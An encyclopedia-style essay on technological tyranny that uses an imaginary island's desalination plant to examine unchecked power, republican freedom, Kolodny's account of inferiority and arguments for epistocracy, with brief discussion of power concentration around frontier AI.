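# Technological tyranny: how control of powerful technology and knowledge can undermine democratic freedom

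## What is technological tyranny?

Technological tyranny is rule that someone gains or keeps by controlling a technology, and that the people under it cannot effectively contest or end. This is a working definition, since the phrase is not an established term. The idea combines an old question, whether unchecked power is wrong even in good hands, with a newer one, whether some technologies make such power easier to get. Writers have applied it to factories, nuclear weapons and surveillance, and now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), whose most capable systems come from only a few companies.

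An imaginary case shows the problem simply. A dry island has 200,000 inhabitants and one desalination plant. Only the five engineers who designed the plant understand it and have the codes to start it. They supply everyone with clean water and charge what the plant costs to run. In a drought they ration water sensibly, supplying the hospital first and the golf course last. They listen to complaints and sometimes change their minds. But no court can overrule them, no vote can dismiss them, and nobody else on the island could build a second plant or run this one. When an engineer retires, the others choose the successor.

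Perhaps nothing is wrong on this island. The islanders are healthy and pay little for water, and an elected water board might well do worse. But a neighbouring island has the same plant, prices and drought rules, and there an elected council can dismiss the engineers and a second team has the manuals. A visitor could not tell the two islands apart by tasting the water or reading the bills. Anyone who thinks the difference in control matters has to explain why, and the classic writers on tyranny vary in how much they help.

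### Tyranny and dictatorship

Aristotle wrote in *Politics* that the most typical tyranny is the arbitrary power of one person who answers to nobody, governs for his own advantage, and therefore governs people against their will. The engineers answer to nobody, but they do not enrich themselves, and most islanders may be content. Aristotle also recognized mixed cases, such as the elected despots of early Greece, who resembled kings in ruling by law over willing subjects and tyrants in ruling as they pleased. In the early modern period, John Locke also emphasized self-interest. His *Second Treatise on Civil Government* defined tyranny as the exercise of power beyond right, which the tyrant uses for his "private separate advantage" and not for the good of those under him.

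Defending the proposed US Constitution in *Federalist No. 47*, James Madison wrote that the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands is "the very definition of tyranny". His definition applies whatever the motives of the people in power, however many of them there are, and whether they inherited their power, seized it or were elected. *The Federalist Papers* also quote Thomas Jefferson's complaint that all the powers of government in Virginia ended up with the legislature. He thought it "no alleviation" that a group exercised them rather than one person. On this view, five engineers who make the water rules, carry them out and judge every dispute about them are tyrants over water, however good their judgment.

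Leaving motive out creates a problem because "tyranny" condemns as well as describes. Calling the kind engineers tyrants can look like assuming that their power is bad instead of arguing for it. The political philosopher Leo Strauss rejected such scruples. In *Restatement on Xenophon's Hiero* (1959), he complained of a social science that could not speak of tyranny as confidently as medicine speaks of cancer. But Strauss wanted to recover the word's classical meaning, and by Aristotle's standard the engineers are at most a borderline case. It is safer to use the word for a structure of power and leave open whether everything with that structure is bad.

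Dictatorship is a form of government in which one person or a small group holds supreme power and no election, legislature or court can overrule or remove them. A benevolent dictator uses this power, or means to use it, for the good of the ruled. Technological tyranny can be narrower than dictatorship. The people of an island might freely elect their parliament and still have no say over their water. The reach of such a partial tyranny depends on how badly people need the thing being controlled and whether they can get it elsewhere. Those who control the island's only water can make the islanders do much more than pay for it, whereas owning the only cinema gives no such power.

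### Looser uses and neighbouring terms

The phrase often has a different meaning. Spiked's opinion piece *How AI will embolden the tyranny of Big Tech* (2024) devotes part of its argument to paralegals and accountants who may lose their jobs. Unemployment is a serious harm, but a firm that puts accountants out of work does not rule them. An article on technology and tyranny at E-International Relations comes closer. It warns that technologies will impose a value system and that people will grow dependent as machines take over their decisions, though the ruler here seems to be the technology itself. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) found the same idea among radical critics of the 1960s and 1970s, who saw technology as a source of domination that ruled all modern thought and activity. Winner also noted how much broader the word "technology" had become.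 Webster's dictionary defined it in 1909 as "industrial science" and in 1961 as the totality of means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture. If technology is everything people use, then every tyranny is technological and the adjective adds nothing. It is informative only when one can identify a particular system, such as a desalination plant, a network of cameras or an AI model, and the people who control it.

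Scholars have two better-established terms for related ideas. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) uses "digital authoritarianism", or "techno-authoritarianism", for the study of how authoritarian rule changes as technology grows more capable, through cheap mass surveillance, predictive policing and control of information. Repression is central to that literature, but the island has none. "Technocracy" means decision-making led by experts, according to *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a handbook overview, in its summary of a chapter by Bertsou and colleagues. A government can appoint technocrats and dismiss them the next year, so technocracy need not be tyranny. Guardianship is the further claim that experts ought to rule because they know better, and it needs a separate argument.

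The engineers do have a concentration of knowledge, which means that a few people hold knowledge, or machines that produce it, that others need in order to judge or resist them. Ordinary expertise is different because other experts can check it. A surgeon knows far more than her patient, but other surgeons can review her work and a court can call them as witnesses. If the island's engineers announce that the plant cannot supply the farms this summer, nobody else can check. A right of appeal would help little, because the appeal judges would have to ask the engineers for the facts. Bertsou and colleagues raise the related worry that AI in government, despite its promise of efficient, evidence-based decisions, can make decisions harder for citizens to understand and question.

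### The moral claim and the causal claim

The worry about the island combines a moral claim and a causal claim, and a person can hold either without the other. The moral claim is that unchecked power wrongs the people under it even when the holder uses it well. The causal claim is that some technologies make unchecked power easier to get and keep.

The moral question can arise with hardly any technology, as when a warlord holds a valley with forty spearmen and settles its quarrels justly. Someone who sees nothing wrong on the island can still accept the causal claim, and even welcome it, on the grounds that the ruled benefit if machines make good rulers harder to overthrow. The two claims also need different support. Showing that the islanders have a complaint against engineers who treat them well requires an argument about what people owe one another, which history cannot supply. One such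 argument is the republican theory of freedom, which *Digital Domination* (2025) applies to advertising and social media algorithms. Whether a technology entrenches its owners is a factual question, and the answer may differ between a water plant and a radio transmitter.

Together, the causal and moral claims give people a reason to object to who controls a technology before anyone has misused it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superhuman AI, combines the two. It argues that the few people in control of such a system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, that a successful coup would become far more likely, and that liberal democracy would rest on their "goodwill and competence". A more cautious paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), points out that concentration by itself does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment.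 Anyone who predicts either must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. That is a fair objection to the causal claim, but it is weaker against the moral claim, which holds that the islanders have a complaint as soon as the means of correction are gone, whatever the engineers do next.

### The argument before AI

In *The Abolition of Man*, lectures published in 1943, the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is a power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. His examples were the aeroplane, the radio and the contraceptive. Some people can withhold each of these from others, and people are also the targets of bombs and propaganda. He thought public ownership would not remove this power, since a government would then hold it over the governed. Lewis anticipated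 a generation of "Conditioners" able to shape the minds of everyone born after them, and he stressed that he was not assuming they would be bad men. He feared them because he thought that people who manufacture the values of others have stepped outside all values themselves and have only impulse left to guide them, not because nobody could vote them out. A reader can reject that diagnosis and still accept his observation about power, but the observation does not distinguish between greater and lesser degrees of power. An airline that refuses a passenger, for example, has limited power over that person in most places, because the passenger can find another airline.

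Eisenhower worried about institutions. His televised farewell of January 17, 1961, held by the National Archives as *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, is famous for its warning about the "military-industrial complex". A few sentences later he turned to science. Research had become complex and costly, task forces of scientists had overshadowed the solitary inventor, and the federal government was paying for a steadily growing share. He saw a danger that government money would come to dominate the nation's scholars, and an "equal and opposite" danger that public policy would become captive to "a scientific-technological elite". He did not say that either had happened. His remedy for the arms industry was an "alert and knowledgeable citizenry", but citizens would find it hard to check a scientific elite if they lacked its knowledge.

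Three years later, the historian and critic Lewis Mumford made a broader argument. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics are small in scale, and the craftsman or farmer directs them. Authoritarian technics began with kingship, around the fourth millennium BC, when rulers organised thousands of people into work armies and bureaucracies that functioned as machines with human parts. The people in these machines could disobey, but Mumford thought automation had removed that weakness. He thought free people went along with the system because it offered them a "magnificent bribe". Everyone may have plenty of food, transport, medical care and entertainment, provided they take what the system offers and ask for nothing else.

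The island's cheap water fits this description well. Mumford's picture differs from the island in other respects, because he located authority in the system itself and believed that its managers and scientists were trapped too. If he was right, replacing the five engineers would change nothing. His history is also too broad to test, since almost any large organisation since the pharaohs could be cited as evidence for it. It is best read as he described it, as a warning rather than a prediction.

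Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that in many cases a technology could have taken several forms, and the choice among them settled a conflict. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic molding machines in his Chicago reaper works at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings at higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then they had allowed him to replace the skilled men who had organised the union. Such results can also be unintended, and Winner found no plot behind the mechanical tomato harvester. It cost more than $50,000 and suited only large growers, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

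Some writers make the stronger claim that certain technologies bring a particular politics with them however people design them. Winner separated two versions of this claim. A technology may *require* a kind of authority, in the practical sense that it will not work without it, or it may only be *strongly compatible* with one. His clearest example of the first was the atom bomb, which is so lethal that any regime must keep it under a rigid chain of command. Advocates of solar power made only the second claim, that dispersed panels suit local self-government. Winner was sceptical even of this, since he expected the effects to depend on the specific hardware and institutions that people built.

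He also distinguished conditions inside the technical system from conditions in the society around it. Even if a ship at sea needs one captain and an obedient crew, as Plato thought, it does not follow that its home port needs a king. The desalination plant requires skilled operators, and perhaps one person with authority to shut a valve in an emergency, but it can run even if the islanders have the power to dismiss them. The bomb's chain of command can likewise exist inside a democracy, although Winner warned that democracies must work to stop its habits from spreading to the rest of society. He feared that the political effects of plutonium fuel would be harder to contain, because guarding it against theft could bring background checks, informers and wiretaps into ordinary citizens' lives.

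### Do machines decide who rules?

The standard reply is that social arrangements, rather than machines, decide who rules. Winner called this view the social determination of technology and thought it had "an obvious wisdom", because it leads people to look for the interests behind a machine. But he objected that, taken literally, it implies that technical things do not matter at all.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a recent version of the reply in *All Watched Over* (2026). He recalls the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who disliked corporate mainframes and helped bring about the personal computer. AI is moving the other way, toward larger data centres and higher costs, and Barak worries that concentrated power could be the "default path". But he denies that computing determines the social outcome, since people, institutions and legislators can choose how to trade efficiency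 and safety against individual autonomy. He says the United States has thrived because of its checks and balances, not the virtue of its presidents.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks tyranny is inevitable, but it does not refute the weaker causal claim that some technologies make unchecked power easier. Barak mostly concedes that claim by speaking of a default path. Timing also matters. Winner held that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit fix the arrangement. The islanders could have demanded a second set of manuals before the plant opened, but they lost most of their bargaining power on the day their old wells ran dry.

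### Some terms from AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which its developers adjust by training it on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Most people who use such a model reach it through the developer's computers, and the developer can refuse to serve them. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks this could become a source of political power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which leading AI companies harm firms they dislike by denying them access to critical applications.

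An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its maker cannot turn off the copies that other people hold, though running a large model still takes expensive hardware.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Carvalho sets a lower bar, using the term for models that exceed the capability of any human and "artificial general intelligence" for models that match humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Technological tyranny does not require AI to escape human control, because people can use AI that they control to rule others. Much of the public fear of superintelligence is about AI escaping control.

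Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims it is meant to pursue, but it doesn't settle whose aims those are. Even if the five engineers solved alignment completely, so that their machine did exactly what they intended, the other islanders would have no more say over their water than before. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes democracy in similar terms, with checks and balances that keep the government's goals in line with the people's. But a government can also bring the people into line with its own goals by restricting what they may say, which strengthens its control at their expense. The paper adds that control is not always zero-sum, because everyone can lose it at once.

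## Why is a benevolent dictator still a dictator?

The five engineers have never harmed the islanders, so any complaint against them must be about their power itself. The republican theory of freedom is the most developed attempt to explain that complaint. Under this theory, which is unrelated to the Republican Party, people are free when nobody dominates them. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power is never used. The historian Quentin Skinner recovered the idea from older writers, and since the 1990s the philosopher Philip Pettit has built a theory of government on it.

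The main rival view of freedom is negative liberty, the absence of actual interference by others. Isaiah Berlin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, defined it by the size of the area in which a person may act "without interference by other persons". By that measure, the islanders are about as free as their neighbours who can dismiss their engineers.

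### The slave of a kind master

Most people find it hard to call a slave free, even if his master lets him travel, trade and speak as he likes and has no wish to stop him. On a simple reading of negative liberty he is free, because nobody interferes with him. But as Lovett and Pettit (2019) explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, he does these things by permission, and can do them only as long as his master remains well disposed. They make the same point about nineteenth-century Anglo-American marriage law, which gave a kindly husband the same power over his wife as a cruel one, even though the kindly husband's wife was better off.

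The vocabulary comes from Rome, where a person who lived under a *dominus*, or master, was a slave, however lenient the master was. Skinner's *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998) traced this idea to the English opponents of Charles I, who objected to living under the king's discretionary powers even when he did not use them. Richard Price, a Welsh minister who wrote pamphlets supporting the American colonists, held that people under the power of masters are not free, even if the masters treat them fairly and kindly. He thought the same was true of whole communities, including colonies under a parliament in which they had no voice.

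Immanuel Kant's complaint was slightly different. His 1793 essay on theory and practice called paternal government the greatest despotism imaginable, because it treats its subjects as children who cannot tell what is good for them and must wait for the ruler to decide how they ought to be happy. Kant objected to a benevolent ruler imposing his own idea of a good life, whereas Price's objection applies even to a ruler who leaves everyone alone. Kant's position is also awkward for republicans to draw on, because he denied that subjects may rebel and relied on their freedom to criticise the ruler in print.

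### Three conditions

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, "on an arbitrary basis", in choices the other is in a position to make. Sparrow (2023) quotes these three conditions in *Friendly AI will still be our master* and then applies them to AI.

Interference covers more than force. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. On the island, if the engineers can tell a farmer that his water depends on his silence, they interfere with his speech by attaching a penalty to it. This is true even if closing the tap would only mean that they stopped helping him.

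In 1997 Pettit called an act arbitrary if the agent could choose or reject it at pleasure, without anything forcing the choice to take account of the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. The word is easy to misread, because an arbitrary act in this sense need not be capricious or unwise. Kind engineers do take account of the islanders' interests, but nothing forces them to. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with the clearer word "uncontrolled", and he has warned against confusing an arbitrary *power* to interfere with a power to interfere *arbitrarily*. A ruler may hold an arbitrary power and make only sensible decisions with it.

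The third condition limits the theory to particular choices. Pettit is chiefly concerned with the basic liberties, which are choices that matter for living well in a given society and that everyone can exercise at once. Examples include speaking, associating with others, moving house and accessing material resources. Someone who can veto your choice of hat has power over you, but you could still be a free person. Controlling an island's only water supply, however, gives someone power over almost all the basic liberties.

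### What kindness cannot change

A benevolent ruler still holds power over people, even if he uses it well. Pettit imagines a corridor of open doors with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. If the doorkeeper likes you, the doors will probably stay open, but you still walk through them only with his permission. Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) extends the point to a doorkeeper who sincerely believes it would be wrong to shut a door on you. He may still come to prefer shutting it, through weakness or malice, and nothing will stop him. Freedom therefore requires independence from other people's wills, "even the goodwill of others".

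A dictator might promise to obey his own laws. This makes life more predictable, but if he can repeal the laws when they become inconvenient, only he restrains himself. If he sets up a court that can overrule him and an army that will obey the court, his subjects are freer because he has given up some of his power. Benevolence can lead a dictator to give up his dictatorship, but while he remains in charge, his subjects lack republican freedom, even if he is certain to stay kind.

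### Why law need not dominate

Republicans hold that interference does not dominate you if it happens on terms you control. This is why they think a democratic state need not dominate its people, even though it taxes, fines and imprisons them, and so interferes with them far more than a kind master does. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) illustrates Pettit's point with a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes with him, but on his instructions. If she had taken the key for his own good, she would be dominating him, even if the wait were the same.

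Citizens cannot each control the law as the drinker controls the key, because they disagree about what the law should be. Pettit argues that they can control the state together by denying it three kinds of power. A constitutional right to leave removes the state's power to keep people from leaving. General laws and independent courts limit its power to pick on individuals instead of treating like cases alike. Elections and contestation limit its power to impose whatever general laws it wishes. Contestation means that people affected by a decision can challenge it before someone who must answer the challenge and can overturn the decision. In *Republicanism*, Pettit required that such challenges could come "from every corner of the society".

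Pettit offers a "tough-luck test" for whether citizens have enough control over the state. Suppose the state decides to build a prison next to your house. If citizens have an adequate and equal share of control, you have good reason to think the decision was bad luck and not the result of anyone's hostility toward you. On the neighbouring island, a farmer who loses water in a drought can appeal to the elected council, which can ask the second team of engineers to check the figures. The system can pass the test even if he loses the appeal. A farmer with the same ration on the first island can only trust that the five engineers have nothing against him.

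Simpson doubts that a voter with one share in several million controls anything, and he does not see how making the shares equal helps. This is a good objection to the claim that citizens give the law to themselves. The tough-luck test requires less than that claim. A state passes if its officials face constraints that protect each citizen and that the officials cannot lift at will, and this does not require any single voter to be decisive. The test is still demanding for real states, because a state with rigged elections or courts that defer to ministers fails it regardless of what is written in its constitution.

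Protection against other people can never be complete, so republicans need a standard for when someone is protected enough. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", you are protected enough if you can look others in the eye without having reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere with you. The test depends on whether you have such a reason, whatever you feel, so a timid citizen who blushes before every official may pass, while a brave slave who stares his master down still fails because he has good reason to be afraid.

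### A 1% chance under a master and under an official

Suppose a master and a water official each have a 1% chance, in any year, of wrongly cutting off the water to your house, and each cut-off would last equally long and do the same damage. If the years are independent, your chance of losing water at least once in ten years is about 9.6% in both cases. If your freedom depends only on how likely others are to interfere, you are equally free under both.

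The 1% chance of a wrongful cut-off can arise in different ways. It is the chance that the person wants to do it, multiplied by the chance that he succeeds if he wants to. The master is kind and rarely wants to, but nothing would stop him. The official might be spiteful and want to quite often, but a second signature, an inspector and a court almost always prevent him.

| | Master | Official |
|---|---|---|
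| Chance that he wants to cut you off | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that he succeeds if he wants to | 100% | 5% |
| Yearly chance of a wrongful cut-off | 1% | 1% |
| Yearly chance if he turns against you for good | 100% | 5% |

A republican looks mainly at the last row. Your safety under the master depends entirely on his good character, and he could raise the risk to certainty by changing his mind. However hostile the official becomes, the risk will rise only to 5% unless he defeats checks that other people maintain. Pettit distinguishes concern based on probability from concern based on power. You have equally strong probability-based concerns about both men. You also have a power-based concern about the master, which does not shrink as he becomes kinder. Your power-based concern about the official is small but not zero, because he still gets his way one time in twenty.

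Republicans can still take the first three rows into account. Lovett and Pettit say that institutions should make interference as unlikely as possible in every situation in which a powerful person might want it, however rare. The republican verdict also doesn't settle where you should live. A sensible person might choose a master with a 0.01% rate over an official with a 10% rate, and accept less freedom in exchange for a more reliable water supply.

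### Is freedom only a matter of probability?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, philosophers who defend negative liberty, think the master's extra power makes no separate difference to your freedom. Carter (2008) says in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* that their dispute with republicans is about what freedom means, not the policies republicans recommend. Carter and Kramer can favour the same courts and elections as republicans because these make interference less likely.

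Carter and Kramer's theory also doesn't imply that a kind master's slave is fully free, because it measures freedom by the *combinations* of actions a person could perform. If a slave may go to market only as long as he bows to his master every morning, he can go to market or refuse to bow, but he can't do both. He has therefore lost some freedom even if his master has never used force. Power usually has this effect, and people with unchecked power usually interfere sooner or later, so on this account too a dictator's subjects will almost always be less free than citizens. As the philosopher Goldwater notes, Carter and Kramer accept that this makes the slave's unfreedom a matter of likelihood, and Pettit does not think this is good enough.

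Kramer supports his view with the case of a gentle giant, which Simpson retells. The giant could crush everyone in the neighbourhood, but he lives alone, forages and meditates. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates his neighbours but denies that he makes them less free. Many people will agree with Kramer, since the neighbours can do everything they could do if the giant did not exist.

Pettit's best reply is that if freedom were just a low chance of interference, a slave could become freer by learning to charm his master, and Pettit thinks nobody can become free by "cozying up to the powerful". Carter and Kramer can answer that the charming slave gains safety only by giving up every combination of actions that includes being rude. That seems right, but it does not settle the case of a master who is reliably kind and wants no compliments, on which the two sides simply disagree. Simpson observes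 that "She will not interfere, but she could" invites the republican verdict, while reversing the clauses invites the other one.

In the example of the master and the official, a defender of negative liberty can say that you are equally free under both and that something else differs, such as your security or status. He can also object that nobody knows that a master's rate is 1%, and that an estimate based on one man's character is less trustworthy than one based on years of court records. This second objection applies to most real cases, so republicans have a distinctive claim only about power that is both unchecked and known to be safe, which is what the benevolent dictator's admirers say he offers.

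### Could everyone else gang up on you?

If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, perhaps nobody can ever be free. Carter and Shnayderman (2019) raise this objection in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* to a related theory, which also counts possible but improbable constraints as limits on freedom. Simpson developed the objection into a full argument against Pettit.

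Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. No master can interfere with him alone, but any two can together. In the first case, one master is eager to interfere and the other two are benevolent. The slave is clearly in the power of the benevolent two, because either could join the eager one. In the second case, all three are benevolent. The slave is safer, but he still depends on their continuing goodwill and would be wise to keep them happy. According to Simpson, a republican who says that goodwill never makes anyone free must conclude that the three masters jointly dominate the slave.

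He then replaces the slave with a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. In this example, every villager has sincerely come to reject caste, and the man no longer thinks of danger. But only the villagers' convictions protect him, and Pettit holds that convictions are not enough. The same is true of anyone who lives among people who could combine against him. The police cannot solve the problem, because they are part of a state that somebody must control. Republicans rely on the people to control it by being ready to resist a bad government. But a people strong enough to resist a government is also strong enough to crush any individual. The people therefore dominate everyone if they have this collective power, and the state does if they lack it. Simpson concludes that freedom must depend partly on other people's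 civic virtue, as older republicans believed.

Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might cooperate do not yet have the power to do so. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Many people live nearby, and any two of them could overpower her. But even two who would like to attack her cannot do so together unless each knows that the other is willing and they share a plan, such as a time and a place. In a healthy society, it is risky to ask neighbours whether they would join such an attack. The two are only a potential team, and do not dominate her, until they have both this shared knowledge and a plan. They then become a capable team and dominate her even if they never attack.

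The distinction explains some cases of oppression well. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black man entering a café full of white customers in the American South in the early twentieth century. Every customer knows that if one of them orders him out, the rest will back it up. They dominate him without having to meet and plan, even on a day when they let him drink his coffee. In another society, the same strangers would be no threat. Lovett and Pettit also argue that citizens as a whole can act together effectively against a government that breaks the constitution, because they have civic groups, traditions of protest and an expectation of support. Those same norms make it hard to recruit anyone against a randomly chosen neighbour. Pettit later compared citizens to drivers, who jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no corresponding plan for attacking cyclists.

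This reply defeats the claim that everyone dominates everyone. But Lovett and Pettit admit that the three benevolent masters could easily form a team, and that the slave might therefore have good reason to fear them without being dominated by them. That fear would rest on the probability of future domination, much as Carter and Kramer would say. The driving analogy is also less reassuring for minorities than for random individuals, because a hostile majority has a ready plan, which is to elect a government that promises to persecute them. Pettit can say that a constitution permitting this fails the tough-luck test, but a constitution that forbids it survives only if enough people defend it, so Simpson is right that institutions need some civic virtue to support them. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, finds that republican freedom may be possible but that its standard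 of protection is too vague to settle the question.

None of this shows that people under a benevolent dictator are free. He already commands people who expect one another to obey, so he does not have to find accomplices or wonder whether they share his wishes. The five engineers know one another, hold the codes and meet every day, so by any standard they are able to act together. A republican who gave up on perfect freedom could still say that the engineers have far more power over the islanders than a crowd of strangers has over a jogger.

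### Is the real complaint about inferiority?

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks republicans have noticed a real wrong but misdescribed it. In his view, people object to having a superior, and this objection is basic. In an interview about his book *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2024) called non-inferiority "a freestanding value". On his account, one person can stand above another by having more power, authority or unearned regard, such as courtesy and others' willingness to serve that person's interests.

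In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny argues by elimination. Wilson (2024), reviewing the book, explains the argument with an idealised state that meets everyone's needs and uses force only when it has a right to. Its subjects cannot complain of neglect or violated rights, yet most people think the state still has something to justify to them. Kolodny thinks this is because some people are ruling others. He does not object to every inequality, because "tempering factors" can make one harmless. The inequality may be brief, limited in scope or easy to escape, or the two people may be equals in some other important relationship. For example, a driving instructor has authority over a pupil for only an hour, which does not make the pupil the instructor's inferior.

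Kolodny claims that his theory has two advantages over Pettit's. First, it covers wrongs that involve no power to interfere. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) imagines laws that announce harsher punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on Black people, although both penalties deter equally well. These laws give nobody power over Black people's choices, but they mark Black people as worth less. Second, his theory avoids the problem of universal domination, because a crowd that could conceivably unite against you is not your superior. He calls the republican complaint an "unstable amalgam" of a worry about invasion and a worry about hierarchy.

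Pettit answers that the slave's first complaint is surely that his master has power over him, and that his lower rank follows from this. He also argues that inferiority, as Kolodny defines it, depends too much on attitudes, because it arises only if the stronger party uses or endorses the power or the weaker one submits. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. If he were entirely well-meaning and regretted that power, she might no longer count as his inferior. Pettit thinks her main grievance would remain, because the law would still give Torvald that power.

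A benevolent dictator who is humble, takes no pleasure in his position and never exploits it might escape part of Kolodny's objection, but not Pettit's. Kolodny also requires, among other things, that a state's officials serve impersonal reasons and answer to the people, and that citizens have equal influence over them. But Pettit points out that Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is strictly necessary, and Wilson thinks the case for democracy is vulnerable on this point. If equal consideration is enough to remove inferiority, a very fair dictator could perhaps remove it. Kolodny's theory gives a better account of insult and caste, while Pettit's gives a firmer reason to want a ruler's power checked in advance. Slavery and caste are wrong for many reasons, so there is no need to choose only one.

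### If the republican account is wrong

Unchecked power has four drawbacks that do not depend on the republican definition of freedom. They remain even if Carter and Kramer are right that the islanders have lost no freedom so long as the water flows.

One problem with benevolent rule is insecurity. A farmer who plants olive trees must wait years for a full crop, so he needs to know what the water rules will be long after today's engineers have retired. If the rules were set by law, he could read them and see how hard they are to change. When the engineers set the rules and choose their own successors, he has to guess how people not yet chosen will behave. Even if the water never fails, he may plant a faster-growing but less valuable crop instead.

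People also censor themselves. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could dismiss a worker for speaking out about politics but does not do so at election time. A worker who knows the employer has this power may stay silent anyway. The employer then has no need to dismiss anyone, and someone who counted only dismissals would wrongly conclude that speech at the firm was free. A long record without interference is therefore weak evidence that people are doing what they would choose if no one had such power over them.

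People living under a benevolent dictator may also resort to flattery. *Digital Domination* borrows Pettit's example of someone who heaps praise on a belligerent partner to avoid an outburst. Even if the praise works, one adult has still spent the evening managing another's temper. Similarly, people on the island might invite the engineers to every wedding and laugh at their jokes, even if the engineers never asked them to.

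Insecurity, self-censorship and flattery all depend on people knowing and worrying about the dictator's power, so a perfectly trusted dictator might cause very little of them. Unequal standing is harder for a dictator to remove through kindness. An islander can ask for more water, and the engineers may listen and agree, but they never have to ask him for anything, and he has no say in who hears the next request.

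## Does knowing more give anyone the right to rule?

If an islander wants a say over his water, the five engineers can reply that they understand the plant and he does not. People have defended guardianship on this ground since antiquity, and the political scientist Robert Dahl was one of its leading modern critics. The philosopher David Estlund introduced the word "epistocracy" for government by those who know, which includes milder systems that only give knowledgeable people more votes. An epistocracy can keep elections that let voters remove their rulers, while people under a guardianship can remove theirs only by revolting.

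### The ship and the jury

In *The Republic*, Plato has Socrates compare a city to a ship. The captain is strong but a little deaf and short-sighted, and he knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, although none of them has learned to steer, and they insist that steering can't be taught. They drug the captain, seize the ship and raid its stores. They call anyone who helps them a fine pilot and dismiss the one person who studies the stars and winds as a useless "star-gazer". Socrates adds that just as sick people go to the doctor, people who need governing should go to someone able to govern.

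Plato wanted rulers with more than technical skill. He thought that only philosophers grasp what is truly good, and that their love of truth makes them temperate and indifferent to money. But even he thought such people are rare and easily corrupted. In his view, gifted people become exceptionally bad if they are badly educated, and friends and fellow citizens flatter a promising young man so that they can use his power later.

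In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) makes a more modest argument, which does not require anyone as wise as Plato's philosophers. He imagines three juries. The first convicts the defendant without considering the evidence, the second relies on conspiracy theories, and the third convicts him because he is a Muslim. All three wrong the defendant even if he is guilty. Brennan concludes that people have a right to competent decisions whenever the stakes are high and the decision-makers impose the result by force. The group deciding must be competent and morally reasonable, and it must also reach each decision competently and reasonably.

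Brennan extends his argument from juries to voters. Voters choose who will command the police and set trade policy, and the losing side, children and foreign residents all have to obey. If most voters choose at random, or out of racism, they expose all these people to serious risks without good grounds. A single vote rarely changes a result, so voters have little incentive to inform themselves. Brennan therefore considers letting people vote only if they pass an exam, like a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. He claims only that this would be less unjust than universal suffrage. In his 2016 book *Against Democracy*, he says that rule by the knowledgeable may be better than democracy and that it is time to experiment and find out.

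Republicans should take this argument seriously, because it concerns the people subject to power as well as the quality of the results. Someone outvoted by neighbours who haven't thought about the issue is also at the mercy of others. But Munn, in *Against Democracy Epistocracy*, points out that those who fail the exam would live under a government they had no part in choosing, so the exam would move the loss of control from one group to another. Munn also complains that Brennan never says how much competence is enough, although existing democracies already require voters to understand what voting is.

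Brennan's principle does little to justify rule by the five engineers either. It applies to each decision separately, so a good record does not excuse a careless ruling. A defendant whose jury ignored the evidence can challenge the verdict only if another court will hear him, and the islanders have nowhere to appeal the engineers' decisions. Anyone who believes in a right to competent government therefore has a reason to want a second team of engineers, as the neighbouring island has.

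### What guardians would have to know

Plato's pilot knows how to reach a port, but the passengers may disagree about which port. Similarly, the engineers know how much water the plant can produce, but this doesn't tell them whether farms matter more than gardens. Dahl (1985) centred his reply on this point in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. He argued that guardians would need moral understanding of what is good for the public, "instrumental" knowledge of how the world works, and the virtue to pursue the public good instead of their own.

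Dahl chose nuclear weapons because the case for guardianship seems strongest there. Few issues are so technical, and mistakes could kill millions. Yet many of the hardest questions are moral. He asked whether a country may threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight, which targets it may attack, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. In a 1962 war game at the West German defence ministry, 10 to 15 million people would have died even though the players chose only military targets. Physicists and generals can estimate such deaths, but Dahl saw no reason to think they were better than other people at judging what would justify them. He suspected that their training might even dull their moral sense.

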